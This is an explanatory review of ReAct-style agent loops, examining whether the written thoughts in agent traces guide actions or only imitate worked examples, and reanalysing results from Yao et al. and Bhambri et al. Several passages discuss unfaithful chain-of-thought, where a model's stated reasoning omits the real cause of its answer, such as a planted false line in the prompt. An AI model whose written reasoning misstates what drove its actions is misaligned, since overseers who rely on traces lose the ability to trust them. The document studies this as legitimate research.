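# ReAct-Style Agent Loops: Do Written Thoughts Interpret the Task or Only Look Like Reasoning?

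## How a ReAct agent works and what its trace might mean

A ReAct agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. At each step, the model writes a short passage of reasoning and names an action. The program performs the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting". Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google introduced the method in *ReAct* (2022) and tested it on factual questions, a text game set in a household and a mock shopping site. Today's coding agents use the same basic loop, although much of the detail has changed.

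A ReAct agent seems to explain itself as it works because its reasoning appears in ordinary sentences next to each step. Yao and colleagues considered this an advantage of the method because a person could read the sentences and learn why the agent acted as it did. Other researchers doubt that the sentences reveal this. The model might be working out what the task requires, or it might be imitating the look of reasoning in its prompt, and either process can produce the same text.

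### From prompt to loop

A language model continues a text called the prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model carries nothing over from earlier requests, so anything that should influence the next line has to be in the prompt.

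A person can change a model's behaviour without changing the model by putting a worked example, which is a task with its solution written out, ahead of the new task in the prompt. The model tends to continue the text in the same manner. For their main experiments, Yao and colleagues put one to six worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, and gave it no further training. People had made the examples by solving tasks and typing their thoughts alongside their actions.

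An agent loop is a program that calls the model again and again, carries out the action it names and adds the result to the prompt. Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, published code for a version that runs on GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the same period. The loop for the household game takes about twenty lines:

1. The script builds a prompt from one sentence of instruction, two worked examples, a description of the room and the goal.
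2. It sends the prompt to the model and keeps the reply up to the first line break.
3. It passes that line to the game as a command and collects the game's response.
4. If the line begins with "think:", the script throws the game's response away and puts "OK." in its place.
5. It adds the line and the response to the end of the prompt and goes back to the model, until the game ends or the model has written 49 lines.

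Everything in a ReAct agent apart from the model is the scaffold, which some writers call the harness. When the model writes a line beginning "think:", that line is a thought. Any other line it writes is an action, and the response to an action is an observation. The trace is the full record of thoughts, actions and observations.

The question-answering version also needs a parser, code that splits the model's text into a thought and an action. The script adds "Thought 1:" to the prompt and stops the model when it reaches "Observation 1:". Without this stop, the model would go on to make up the search result, because a search result comes next in the examples. The parser then splits the text at "Action 1:". If the model has left out that label, the script keeps the first line as the thought and prompts the model again for the action alone. After seven rounds without an answer, the script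 submits a blank one.

In the question-answering version, a thought appears at every step because the script supplies its label in advance. Some newer scaffolds get the same effect with an instruction. In *CausalGame* (2026), a test of causal thinking in game-playing agents, the scaffold inserts a reminder before every turn that the agent must explain its reasoning before calling any tool, along with three questions to answer. In these setups, the presence of a thought doesn't show that the step called for one. The household game leaves more to the model, which can produce either "think:" or a command, though the worked examples still supply the usual places for a thought.

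The ReAct loop is still in use. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a version in which OpenAI's coding agent either requests a tool or writes a closing message, which ends the turn. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the output and sends the entire history back to the model. When the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. Models now have a built-in format for requesting tools, so the scaffold no longer has to extract commands from prose.

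### The formal definition

Yao and colleagues state the idea in the usual notation for decision problems. At time t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ from a set A of possible actions. It chooses by a policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action in a given context. The context is everything that has happened so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

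In the household game, A contains commands for going to places and for taking, opening or cleaning things. ReAct enlarges this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, meaning any text at all. A thought is an element âₜ of L. It has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation, so the only thing it changes is the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

(The "OK." in the household script is a small departure from this. It is the same every time, so it carries no information.)

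A thought can therefore affect the world only by way of later actions, through the altered context from which the model draws them. Suppose the thought is h. The next action then comes from π(a | cₜ, h), and the content of h makes a difference just when some other thought h′ in its place would have given other probabilities:

π(a | cₜ, h) ≠ π(a | cₜ, h′)

The definition does not guarantee this inequality, because a model could write a thought and then produce the same action it would have produced after any other thought.

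The definition also allows a thought and an action to agree without one producing the other. The same model writes both, from nearly the same context. Whatever in the prompt makes "go to the sink" a likely action also makes "next I should go to the sink" a likely thought. A trace in which every action matches the thought before it is therefore to be expected whether the thoughts steered the agent or a common cause produced both.

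### A clean knife, turn by turn

Yao and colleagues reproduce a complete run of the household game. The task is to "put a clean knife in countertop", and the room has six cabinets, three drawers, three countertops, a fridge, a sink and various appliances.

In its first thought, the model plans to find and take a knife, clean it at the sink, and put it on a countertop. The scaffold returns "OK." In its second thought, the model lists the places where a knife is likely to be and proposes to check them one by one, starting with cabinet 1. Cabinet 1 holds a bowl, cabinet 3 a glass bottle, and cabinet 4 a mug. Cabinets 2, 5, and 6 and all three drawers are shut. Countertop 1 has some lettuce and a few utensils on it, and countertop 2 has a knife. The model writes that it has found the knife and should take it, and the agent takes it. After another thought, the agent cleans the knife at the sink,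 and after one more, it puts the knife on countertop 1. The agent completes the task after five thoughts and sixteen actions.

These thoughts closely match one of the worked examples written for cleaning tasks, though on their own they look like competent if plodding reasoning. In the example, the goal is to put a clean lettuce on a dining table. It also has five thoughts, at the same five points. Its plan is to "find and take a lettuce, then clean it with sinkbasin", and the model's plan is the same sentence with the nouns changed. The odd grammar also carries over, from "Now I find a lettuce" in the example to "Now I find a knife" in the run.

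Part of the model's run is not copied from the example. The example's search list starts with the fridge, which suits a lettuce, while the model's list starts with cabinets and drawers, which suits a knife. It is hard to say how strongly this suggests that the model interpreted the task, because its list also includes nearly everything else in the room, even the garbage can and the toaster, and follows the order of the room description from the fridge onwards.

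The model had generated a plan to check the likely places one by one, but the agent passed six closed containers without opening any of them. In the lettuce example, the agent opens a closed fridge. So at this point the run matches neither the model's own thought nor the example, and the agent still found a knife because one happened to be lying in the open.

Yao and colleagues also ran the same game with the thoughts removed from the examples. The agent found the knife on its second move instead of its eleventh. It then tried to clean the knife at the sink while standing at a countertop. When nothing happened, it went around the countertops repeating commands that had already failed. Yao and colleagues argue that a thought would have set the next subgoal, which was to go to the sink. That is plausible, but one pair of runs isn't enough to tell whether the agent with thoughts worked out the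 missing step or only had a fuller pattern to continue.

### Two readings of the trace

One reading of such a trace takes the thoughts at face value. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on building personal agents, describes a thought as a step that "interprets the current state and determines what to do next", and treats this as part of what defines the loop. Under this reading, which we call task interpretation, the agent's behaviour changes when the goal changes, stays the same when only the wording changes, and extends to goals that no example covered.

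On the other reading, the agent is following a template: it reproduces the form of earlier examples and fails when the task departs from them. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) test ReAct with this possibility in mind in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* An earlier version, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), objects that the original experiments always drew the examples and the new task from the same class of problem, without giving a reason. Yao's script confirms that the classes match. It reads the type of task from the game's file name and fetches two examples of that type, so the prompt for an agent with a knife to clean always includes two solved cleaning tasks.

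The readings differ over what the agent's action depends on. If the agent interprets its task, the action depends on the goal and the state of the house. The wording then matters only because it conveys the goal, and the examples only because they teach the format. If the agent follows a template, the action depends on how closely the current text resembles the examples, and the goal only supplies words to fill the template's gaps. Four changes to the knife task should therefore affect the two kinds of agent differently.

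| Change | Task interpretation | Template-following |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Only the wording changes: "a knife, once washed, belongs on a countertop" | The same actions as before | Errors once the sentence stops resembling the examples |
| (b) The goal changes: "put a knife on a countertop without washing it" | No trip to the sink | A trip to the sink anyway |
| (c) An irrelevant sentence of the same form replaces the thought | Worse or different actions, if the interpreting happens in the thought | Little change while the form survives |
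| (d) The examples come from a heating task | A clean knife on a countertop | A trip to the microwave, or breakdown |

A change to the goal has to alter the plan itself, for example by removing a step or reversing two of them. Swapping the knife for a fork isn't enough, because "fork" fits the same slot as "knife" and both readings therefore predict success. A rewording has to break the resemblance to the examples, and changing a word or two to synonyms may leave the template intact.

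Replacing the thought is the weakest of these tests for telling the readings apart. Suppose someone changes "go to sinkbasin" in a thought to "go to fridge", and the agent goes to the fridge. The agent could be acting on its reasoning, but it could also just be repeating a noun from the thought, as the actions in the worked examples regularly do. An agent that understood the goal well, meanwhile, might ignore a silly thought and go to the sink. Yao and colleagues report one case of this kind, in which a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and a run that had failed then succeeded. This is good evidence that thoughts can change actions, but it doesn't show whether the agent understood the task.

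Changing the examples creates a different problem. The household prompt doesn't list the commands, so the agent learns from the examples that the game accepts "clean knife 1 with sinkbasin 1". Without the cleaning examples, the agent may fail because it doesn't know the right phrase, even if it has interpreted the goal well. A fair version of the test has to supply the commands separately.

The two readings can also be true of different parts of the same trace. In the knife run, the plan looks like a filled-in template, but the order of the search reflects at least some understanding of what a knife is. The test with foreign examples needs to be redesigned for current agents, because the prompt items Bolin lists (instructions, tool definitions, permissions and the user's request) include no solved tasks. If such an agent follows a template, the template came from its training, and outsiders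 can seldom check what that training contained.

### Useful, causal and faithful thoughts

People conflate three further questions when they discuss thoughts: whether thoughts improve results, whether a thought causes the action, and whether it truthfully reports the action's causes. Yao and colleagues answer yes to all three in a single paper. They say that agents with thoughts succeed more often, that reasoning guides acting, and that people can inspect the traces "to understand the decision basis of model actions". Each question needs a quite different experiment, and a good result on one does not carry over to the others.

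To test whether thoughts are useful, we can run many tasks with and without them and compare the success rates. To test whether a particular thought is causal, in the sense of the inequality above, we replace it with another thought, keep the rest of the context fixed, and see whether the action changes. Testing faithfulness requires changing something other than the thought. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a workable rule, which is to make a small change to the prompt, note whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the change. In its example, a model judges the conduct of someone called Jordan. If adding the word "secretly" flips the verdict, a faithful explanation must mention the secrecy. An explanation that instead cites a generous colleague is unfaithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures faithfulness by degree.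 For each concept in a question, it compares the concept's actual effect on the answer with the effect the explanation implies. The closer the match across all the concepts, the more faithful the model.

Writing thoughts could be useful even when a particular thought is neither causal nor faithful, as a made-up variant of the knife game shows. Suppose the room description includes a stray remark that someone was cooking at countertop 2. The model writes that knives usually lie on countertops, so countertop 2 is a good place to start, and the agent goes there. An experimenter replaces the thought with one about drawers, and the agent still goes to countertop 2, so the thought was not causal. The experimenter then deletes the stray remark, and the agent goes to cabinet 1 instead. The remark was the cause, and the thought never mentioned it, so the thought was not faithful either. Over a hundred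 games, the agent might still do better with thoughts than without, because later thoughts record that the knife is in hand and still dirty.

Other combinations are possible. A mistaken thought that the knife is in the fridge causes the agent to go there but doesn't help it complete the task. The model might also write that the agent should go to the sink because the task calls for a clean knife. That may be true, but deleting it may change nothing, since the goal is already in the prompt.

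Writers disagree about what to call a true but idle thought like that one. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) calls a text faithful in the "explanatory" sense if it reflects how the model decided, and in the "causal" sense if the decision also depended on the text. The idle thought is faithful only in the explanatory sense.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a stricter standard. They write about chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models produce before an answer, and they require four things of it:

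- Causal relevance: if a step could turn into its own negation and the answer stayed the same, the step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion has to rest on the stated steps and not on something behind them. A model can correctly work out that a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm. Plant a false line in the prompt giving the sum as 32, and it may answer 32 and never mention the line.
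- Completeness: the text has to disclose every important cause, though not every internal computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning has to be correct by ordinary standards.

The last condition, soundness, fits poorly with the other three. Barez and colleagues concede that a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, so soundness is not strictly required, yet they call the four conditions jointly necessary. For agents, it seems better to define faithfulness narrowly, as whether the thought states the considerations that produced the action. A thought can then be faithful even if its reasoning is bad, and whether it also helped cause the action is a separate question to measure.

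Whether written reasoning is faithful matters in practice because people build on the assumption that it is. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025, and it classified 217 as having a method or safety case that relies on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation.

A correct answer doesn't show that the written thoughts describe how the model reached it. One question in the original ReAct experiments was whether the board game San Marco or the board game About Time came out first. The agent searched for San Marco and found a district of Venice. It searched for About Time and found nothing. The model then wrote that About Time is a 2013 film, so San Marco came out first. The agent answered San Marco, which was correct. The trace doesn't show how the model chose that answer. It may really have compared a district with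 a film, in which case the thought faithfully reports bad reasoning. Or it may have learned the right answer about the games in training and written a reason to go with it.

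## What the first ReAct experiments showed

In 2022, Yao and colleagues mostly tested PaLM-540B, prompted with a few worked examples. These results may not hold for newer models trained to reason and use tools, but they matter here because the case for written thoughts began with them.

### Four prompts on factual questions

Two of the four tests used factual questions. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. In FEVER, the model labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The agent could search for an article by title, look up a phrase within it, or submit an answer. A search returned only the first five sentences of the article, or five similar titles if there was no match. Yao and colleagues kept the tool this weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

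The ReAct paper made four prompts from human-written solutions to six HotpotQA questions and three FEVER claims by leaving out different parts. The thoughts-only prompt, which is ordinary chain-of-thought, also needed some rewriting because many of the original thoughts were about what to search for.

| Prompt | Examples contain | HotpotQA (exact match, %) | FEVER (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
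| Standard | Questions and answers | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Thoughts only | Reasoning, no searches | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | Searches, no reasoning | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | Both | 27.4 | 60.9 |

Writing thoughts raised the search agent's score by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER (the difference between the last two rows), or about two more right answers in every hundred. On HotpotQA, the ReAct agent still did worse than the same model with no tools and no thoughts.

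The gain, which Yao and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning guides action, is about as large as the change from using a different sample of questions. The page accompanying Yao's code lists PaLM-540B's ReAct scores on 500 random questions from each dataset as 29.4 and 62.2, which are 2.0 and 1.3 points above the scores in the table. With 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 28% is about two points. Comparing two prompts on the same questions would be less noisy, but the paper gives no margins of error.

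Other changes to the method helped more on HotpotQA. When the software sampled 21 thoughts-only answers and took the most common one, the score rose to 33.4. The best score, 35.1, came from a scaffold rule that switched to this vote whenever the ReAct agent had not answered within seven steps.

The paper prints traces for four randomly chosen FEVER claims. On three, the agent gave the same label with and without thoughts, and one of those labels was wrong. The fourth claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. Both agents ran the same search, but the agent with thoughts wrote that the film dates from 2007 and rejected the claim, while the agent without thoughts accepted it. This fits the view of Yao and colleagues that thoughts help most in putting together the final answer. Most of these claims needed only one search, so there was little to plan.

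### The household game and the shop

There is more to plan in ALFWorld, the household game with the knife. Yao and colleagues tested six types of task on 134 games. For each type, they wrote out solutions to three other games and put two of the three in the prompt. There are three possible pairs, and each can go in either order, so this gave six prompts. For the actions-only agent, they took the thoughts out of the same solutions. (The actions-only prompt they print for cleaning tasks still contains one thought, about taking the lettuce to the table. It may be a slip in the printed copy.)

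The ReAct agent completed 71% of the games in its best trial, 48% in its worst and 57% on average. The best actions-only trial reached 45%, below the worst ReAct trial. Across the six trials, thoughts raised the success rate by 33% to 90% in relative terms, averaging 62%, which implies an average of about 35% for the actions-only agent. BUTLER, an earlier system trained on about 100,000 expert solutions for each task type, completed 37% at best.

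The evidence that thoughts help is much stronger here than on the factual questions. Yao and colleagues describe ReAct as robust to the choice of prompt, which is true of its lead over the actions-only agent but not of its score. Two ReAct trials that differed only in which solved games the prompt included, and in what order, scored 23 points apart. Bhambri and colleagues later found far larger drops when they changed the examples more.

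The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns are for a third agent with restricted thoughts, which the next part explains.

| Task type | Actions only, best | ReAct, average | ReAct, best | Restricted thoughts, average | Restricted thoughts, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 88 | 65 | 92 | 55 | 62 |
| Clean | 42 | 39 | 58 | 59 | 68 |
| Heat | 74 | 83 | 96 | 60 | 87 |
| Cool | 67 | 76 | 86 | 55 | 57 |
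| Look | 72 | 55 | 78 | 23 | 39 |
| Pick two | 41 | 24 | 41 | 24 | 33 |
| All games | 45 | 57 | 71 | 48 | 53 |

The overall actions-only figure of 45% looks odd because four of the six task types are at 67% or higher. Presumably the row for each type uses the best prompt for that type, while the bottom row uses the best single trial across all types. The unweighted average of the best figures by type is 64% for actions only and 75% for ReAct. With the best prompt chosen for each type, the gain from thoughts would therefore have been about 11 points instead of 26.

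The fourth test, WebShop, is the mock shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a customer's instruction and succeeds if its purchase meets every requirement. With one worked example in the prompt, the ReAct agent succeeded on 40.0% of 500 instructions and the actions-only agent on 30.1%. Human experts succeeded on 59.6%. The ten-point gap between the agents is more than three standard errors for samples of this size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment used only one prompt, so we can't tell how much the result depends on the example in it.

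Yao and colleagues also ran ReAct on GPT-3, which completed 78.4% of the household games. They conclude that the method works across models. But they report no actions-only run on GPT-3, so although the result shows that GPT-3 plays the games well with thoughts in its prompt, we can't tell whether the thoughts helped.

### Thoughts that only name the current subgoal

Adding thoughts to an agent puts more information in the prompt and also lets the model write more text before it acts. Yao and colleagues ran a third version of the household game that partly separates these effects. They kept the solved games but replaced the thoughts with ones that only break down the goal or name the current subgoal. They based this version on Inner Monologue, a method for controlling robots in which the text between actions is limited to the state of the environment and what remains to be done. The new thoughts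 contain no reasoning about when a subgoal is complete, what the next one should be, or where an object is likely to be.

The agent with restricted thoughts and the ReAct agent both write thoughts, so the difference in their results must come from what the thoughts contain or how they are arranged. The average success rate was roughly 35% without thoughts, 48% with restricted thoughts and 57% with ReAct's full thoughts, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having any thoughts at all. In the best trials, however, the rates were 45%, 53% and 71%, so most of the benefit came from the fuller content.

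The restricted thoughts are also more frequent and more repetitive. In the printed example for cleaning tasks, the sentence "First I need to find a lettuce" appears four times, with one action between copies. An agent that follows a template could learn to repeat itself. In the knife task, the model first planned to take "a clean knife" and put it on a countertop, leaving out the washing. The agent put the dirty knife on the countertop. The model then kept writing that it needed to put the knife there, and the agent kept trying. Yao and colleagues suggest that the words "a clean knife" led the model to treat the knife as already washed. The repetition in the examples could also have caused the loop, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

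Cleaning was the only task type on which restricted thoughts clearly did better than full thoughts, with an average of 59% against 39%. This is puzzling because if full thoughts help by keeping track of subgoals, they should help with cleaning, which has a step between finding the object and putting it down. Heating and cooling also have such a step, and full thoughts did much better on those tasks. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

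The experimenters would have needed a version with neutral filler of the same length to measure the effect of the extra text alone. In the more recent *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), a study of agents that solve abstract puzzles, removing a scratchpad for thoughts lowered the success rate from 57.50% to 51.75%. That comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of extra text from the benefit of a private place to write it.

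### Two hundred traces read by hand

Yao and colleagues also read a sample of HotpotQA traces, with 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from ReAct and the same from the thoughts-only prompt. They classed 47% of the ReAct failures as reasoning errors and 23% as searches that returned nothing useful. In another 29%, the answer was right but did not match the reference wording. Of the thoughts-only failures, they classed 16% as reasoning errors, 56% as invented facts or reasoning, and 28% as correct answers worded differently from the reference.

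Access to Wikipedia therefore seems to have eliminated most invention. None of the ReAct failures involved it, and among the correct answers, about three ReAct traces contained false facts or reasoning, compared with seven thoughts-only traces. But reasoning errors became more common. Because the two methods failed about equally often, their shares of failures work out to roughly 34 reasoning errors per hundred questions for ReAct and 11 for thoughts only. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which gives the model less freedom in how it reasons.

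The mismatched answers also matter for the scores, because they make up about 21% of the questions for ReAct, far more than the 1.7 points that thoughts added.

The reasoning errors include loops, in which the model gets stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues call these loops frequent and specific to ReAct, but don't count them separately. They suspect the cause is greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. This would make sense, because once a thought and an action have appeared twice in the prompt, a third copy is a likely continuation. The model would then be copying its own trace as it copies a worked example. The researchers don't test this explanation, but suggest better decoding as future work.

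In another reasoning error, the model seems to have followed a template that didn't fit. The question names nine members of the cast of *Hairspray* and asks for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. In one worked example, the thought is a plan to search for two people, find their professions, and then find the one they share. The model wrote the same kind of plan with all nine names in it. Instead of making the obvious search for *Hairspray*, the agent began searching for the cast members one at a time, although it was limited to seven steps.

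Two of the thoughts-only traces have a similar problem. One worked example compares the founding dates of two magazines, notes that the first date is smaller, and concludes that the first magazine is older. Asked whether Vanderbilt or Emory University came first, the model gave the dates as 1873 and 1836, wrote that the first number was larger, and concluded that Vanderbilt came first. It made the same mistake about the ages of two basketball players. In both cases, the model compared the numbers correctly but then wrote the conclusion that the example would have suggested. Its final answer to the university question was "Emory", which was correct but contradicted its thought.

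### Training on 3,000 traces

Yao and colleagues also trained two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, to produce traces. They had PaLM-540B answer HotpotQA questions with the ReAct prompt and kept 3,000 traces that ended in a correct answer. They did the same for the other three prompts.

Before training, ReAct was the worst of the four methods on the smaller models, which couldn't learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After training, it was the best. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompted version of the 62-billion-parameter model, which, once trained, beat every prompted version of PaLM-540B. Training on questions and answers, or on thoughts alone, worked much worse than training on traces that included searches, with or without thoughts. Yao and colleagues argue that training without searches teaches a model to memorise facts,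 some of them false, while training with searches teaches it how to look facts up. If so, the trained models benefited more from searching than from writing thoughts.

The result is hard to use as evidence that the thoughts interpret the task. The filter checked only the final answer, so it would have passed traces that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. At the 6% rate found in the hand-read sample, about 180 of the 3,000 traces would be of this kind. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 64 traces each, so the models saw each trace about 85 times, and the test questions came from the same dataset. The models may have learned when to search, or they may have learned the template more thoroughly.

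### What the traces let a person see

The claim that thoughts improve results is well supported for the household game and the shop, but only weakly for factual questions. Yao and colleagues also claim that people can interpret the traces and see the basis for the agent's decisions in them.

The hand-read sample gives the interpretability claim some support. A reader could tell a failed search from a bad inference, and could tell whether a fact came from Wikipedia or from the model, which helps locate where a run went wrong. But the paper reports no second reader to check the labels, and no test of whether readers could predict the agent's next action from its thoughts.

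In their summary for Google's research blog, Yao and colleagues present thought editing as a new way for people and agents to work together. They demonstrate it with a single household run, which a person rescued by editing two thoughts, less work than typing tens of actions. The rescue doesn't show that the agent relies on thoughts in particular, since the same hints might have worked just as well in the instructions or in an observation. The paper leaves systematic study to later work. Experimenters have since replaced agents' thoughts on a larger scale, and *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) includes a test with thoughts that the model wrote for a different episode.

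None of the 2022 experiments tests whether the thoughts are faithful, and one of the paper's own successful examples gives reason to doubt that they are. A WebShop customer wanted a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for under $50. Without thoughts, the agent bought the first product listed, a strawberry banana snack for $85. With thoughts, the model noted what was wrong with each listed product, and the agent opened one that turned out to come in apple cinnamon. The model then wrote that the pack of 6 "seems good to buy", but the agent selected the pack of 16 and received full marks.

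## How much the examples in the prompt decide

The worked examples in a ReAct prompt teach the model how to phrase a command, when to write a thought, what to put in it, and how a task of this type is usually solved. Yao and colleagues varied the thoughts but always took the examples from the same type of task as the new one. Bhambri and colleagues altered the examples in twelve ways, using models from 2023 and 2024. They concluded that an agent's success depends mainly on how closely the examples resemble the new task, and very little on the thoughts. Their evidence that resemblance matters is fairly good, although part of it has a more mundane explanation. Their evidence that the thoughts matter little is weaker, and the results from Claude 3 Opus, the model that did best with the standard ReAct prompt, contradict that claim.

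### Twelve altered prompts

Bhambri and colleagues tested whether it matters where the thoughts appear among the actions, what they contain, and how similar the examples are to the new task. For each question, they rewrote the solved household games in the prompt but left the new game and the simulator as they were in Yao's code. Most of the sample lines below come from an example in which the agent finds an apple in the garbage can and puts it on a side table.

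| Question | Alteration to the examples | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Position | All thoughts moved to the start | "Once I find an apple, next I need to take it." |
| Position | Moved to the start, with names removed | "First I need to find the object." |
| Content | Placebo | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." |
| Content | Sentences reordered | "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple (3)." |
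| Content | Two failed actions added | "put apple 3 in/on sidetable", before the agent has the apple |
| Content | Failed actions with explanations | "Nothing happens because I do not have apple 3." |
| Similarity | Synonyms for objects and places | "go to refrigerator 1" instead of "go to fridge 1" |
| Similarity | Different goal location, plus pointless repetition | A second visit to dining table 2 |
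| Similarity | Shortest possible solution | The search starts at the garbage can, where the apple is |
| Similarity | Six examples, one of each type | The matching example comes last |
| Similarity | One of the two examples from another type | For a heating task, one solved placing task |
| Similarity | Both examples from another type | For a heating task, two solved placing tasks |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct played all 134 games. Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 played only 60, ten of each type, because of the cost. The first version of the paper, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, covers only the household game and does not test an agent that writes no thoughts. The 2025 version adds that agent, the mock shopping site WebShop and more models.

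The two versions report different standard ReAct scores for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 44.7% in the first and 50.7% in the second, but its scores with altered prompts are the same in both. They also list the same GPT-4 scores under different model numbers, 0613 in the first and 0314 in the second. All the figures below are from the 2025 version.

### Moving, reordering and replacing the thoughts

The table gives success rates in percent on the household games.

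| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44 | not run | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Moved to start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Moved, no names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reordered | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
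| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Failures explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |

Many of these differences are small given the number of games played. The standard error of a success rate p over n games is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-4-0613 with ReAct, that is √(0.267 × 0.733 / 60), or about 0.057. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 11 points either way, so the model's true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 38%. Bhambri and colleagues report narrower margins, about 9 points for a score like this one. Those margins fit a sample of 100 games, but none of the models played that number.

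The margin for a difference between two scores is wider still. Two scores from 60 games have to be about 17 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and two scores from 134 games about 12. (All the agents played from the same pool of games, so a game-by-game comparison might detect smaller differences, but the paper reports only totals.)

Moving the thoughts to the start raised the score of every model except Claude 3 Opus, and the gains for GPT-3.5-Turbo and the older GPT-4 were larger than chance would explain. Bhambri and colleagues infer that alternating thoughts and actions is not what makes the agents succeed. This seems right for the household game. They also point out that the rearrangement is possible only because nothing in the house changes unless the agent changes it, so a plan made at the start stays valid. For an agent working on a live website or a shared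 codebase, the initial plan may not stay valid.

The researchers print the thoughts from several attempts at one task, putting a pencil on a shelf. With the standard prompt, the agent picked up the pencil, but the model then wrote that shelf 1 was empty, so it needed to find another shelf. At shelf 2, it treated a mug already there as a problem, and the run failed. With the thoughts moved to the start and the names removed, the model copied the example's thought almost word for word, planning to "find and take the object, then put it on the desired location", and the agent succeeded. That thought never mentioned a pencil or a shelf and would suit any placing task in the game, so the agent must have got both from the task description. This is only one trace, chosen by the researchers, but it shows that an agent can act on the right goal after a thought that contains nothing about it.

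Reordering the sentences in the thoughts made no detectable difference to any model. The reordered thoughts contain the same information, so an agent that used them should also have been unaffected. The result is therefore consistent with the models using the thoughts or not using them, though Bhambri and colleagues take it as a sign that they were not.

The placebo is a better test because it removes the information from the thoughts, so success should fall if their content guides the agent. For Claude 3 Opus, success fell from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 of 60 games to 18. For the other four models, the change was within the range of chance. Bhambri and colleagues mention Claude's decline but still conclude that content matters little, which gives four unclear results more weight than the one clear result.

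The agent without thoughts gives a more useful comparison. Thoughts seemed to help GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude 3 Opus, and both scored lower with the placebo than with real thoughts. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-0613 did worse with thoughts, and replacing those thoughts with the placebo raised their scores a little. All four models scored lower with the placebo than with no thoughts. Most of these gaps are too small to rely on individually, but together they suggest that the content of the thoughts matters for the models that benefit from them, which a mean over all the models would hide.

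The prompt that Bhambri and colleagues print for the failed-actions condition contains no thoughts. It is the actions-only prompt with two mistakes added, and the differences between its scores and the actions-only scores are all within the range of chance. Bhambri and colleagues compare the high scores in this condition with ReAct's and argue that pointing out mistakes helps more than useful guidance. GPT-4-0613's 60% is another instance of the model doing better without thoughts.

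The experimenters altered only the thoughts in the examples, never a thought the agent had written during the game just before it acted. Bhambri and colleagues report that the models reproduced the steps they saw in the examples, but the experimenters didn't control what the models wrote. The paper prints no thoughts from a placebo run, so a reader can't tell whether the model repeated the line about deep breaths or went back to planning. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a prompt and doesn't show whether a given thought caused the action after it.

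### Examples from another type of task

The third question produced the paper's best-known result, in the last row below. The figures are again success rates in percent.

| Examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50 |
| New goal location, repetition | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
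| Shortest solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Six examples | 32 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50 |
| One from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20 | 60 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

When both examples came from another type of task, success fell to between 0 and 6.6%, a drop too large for the margin of error to explain. Bhambri and colleagues argue that the switch should hardly have affected an agent that reasoned about its task, because the types share up to 80% of their actions. On their account, the model retrieves something close to the answer from its prompt and adapts it.

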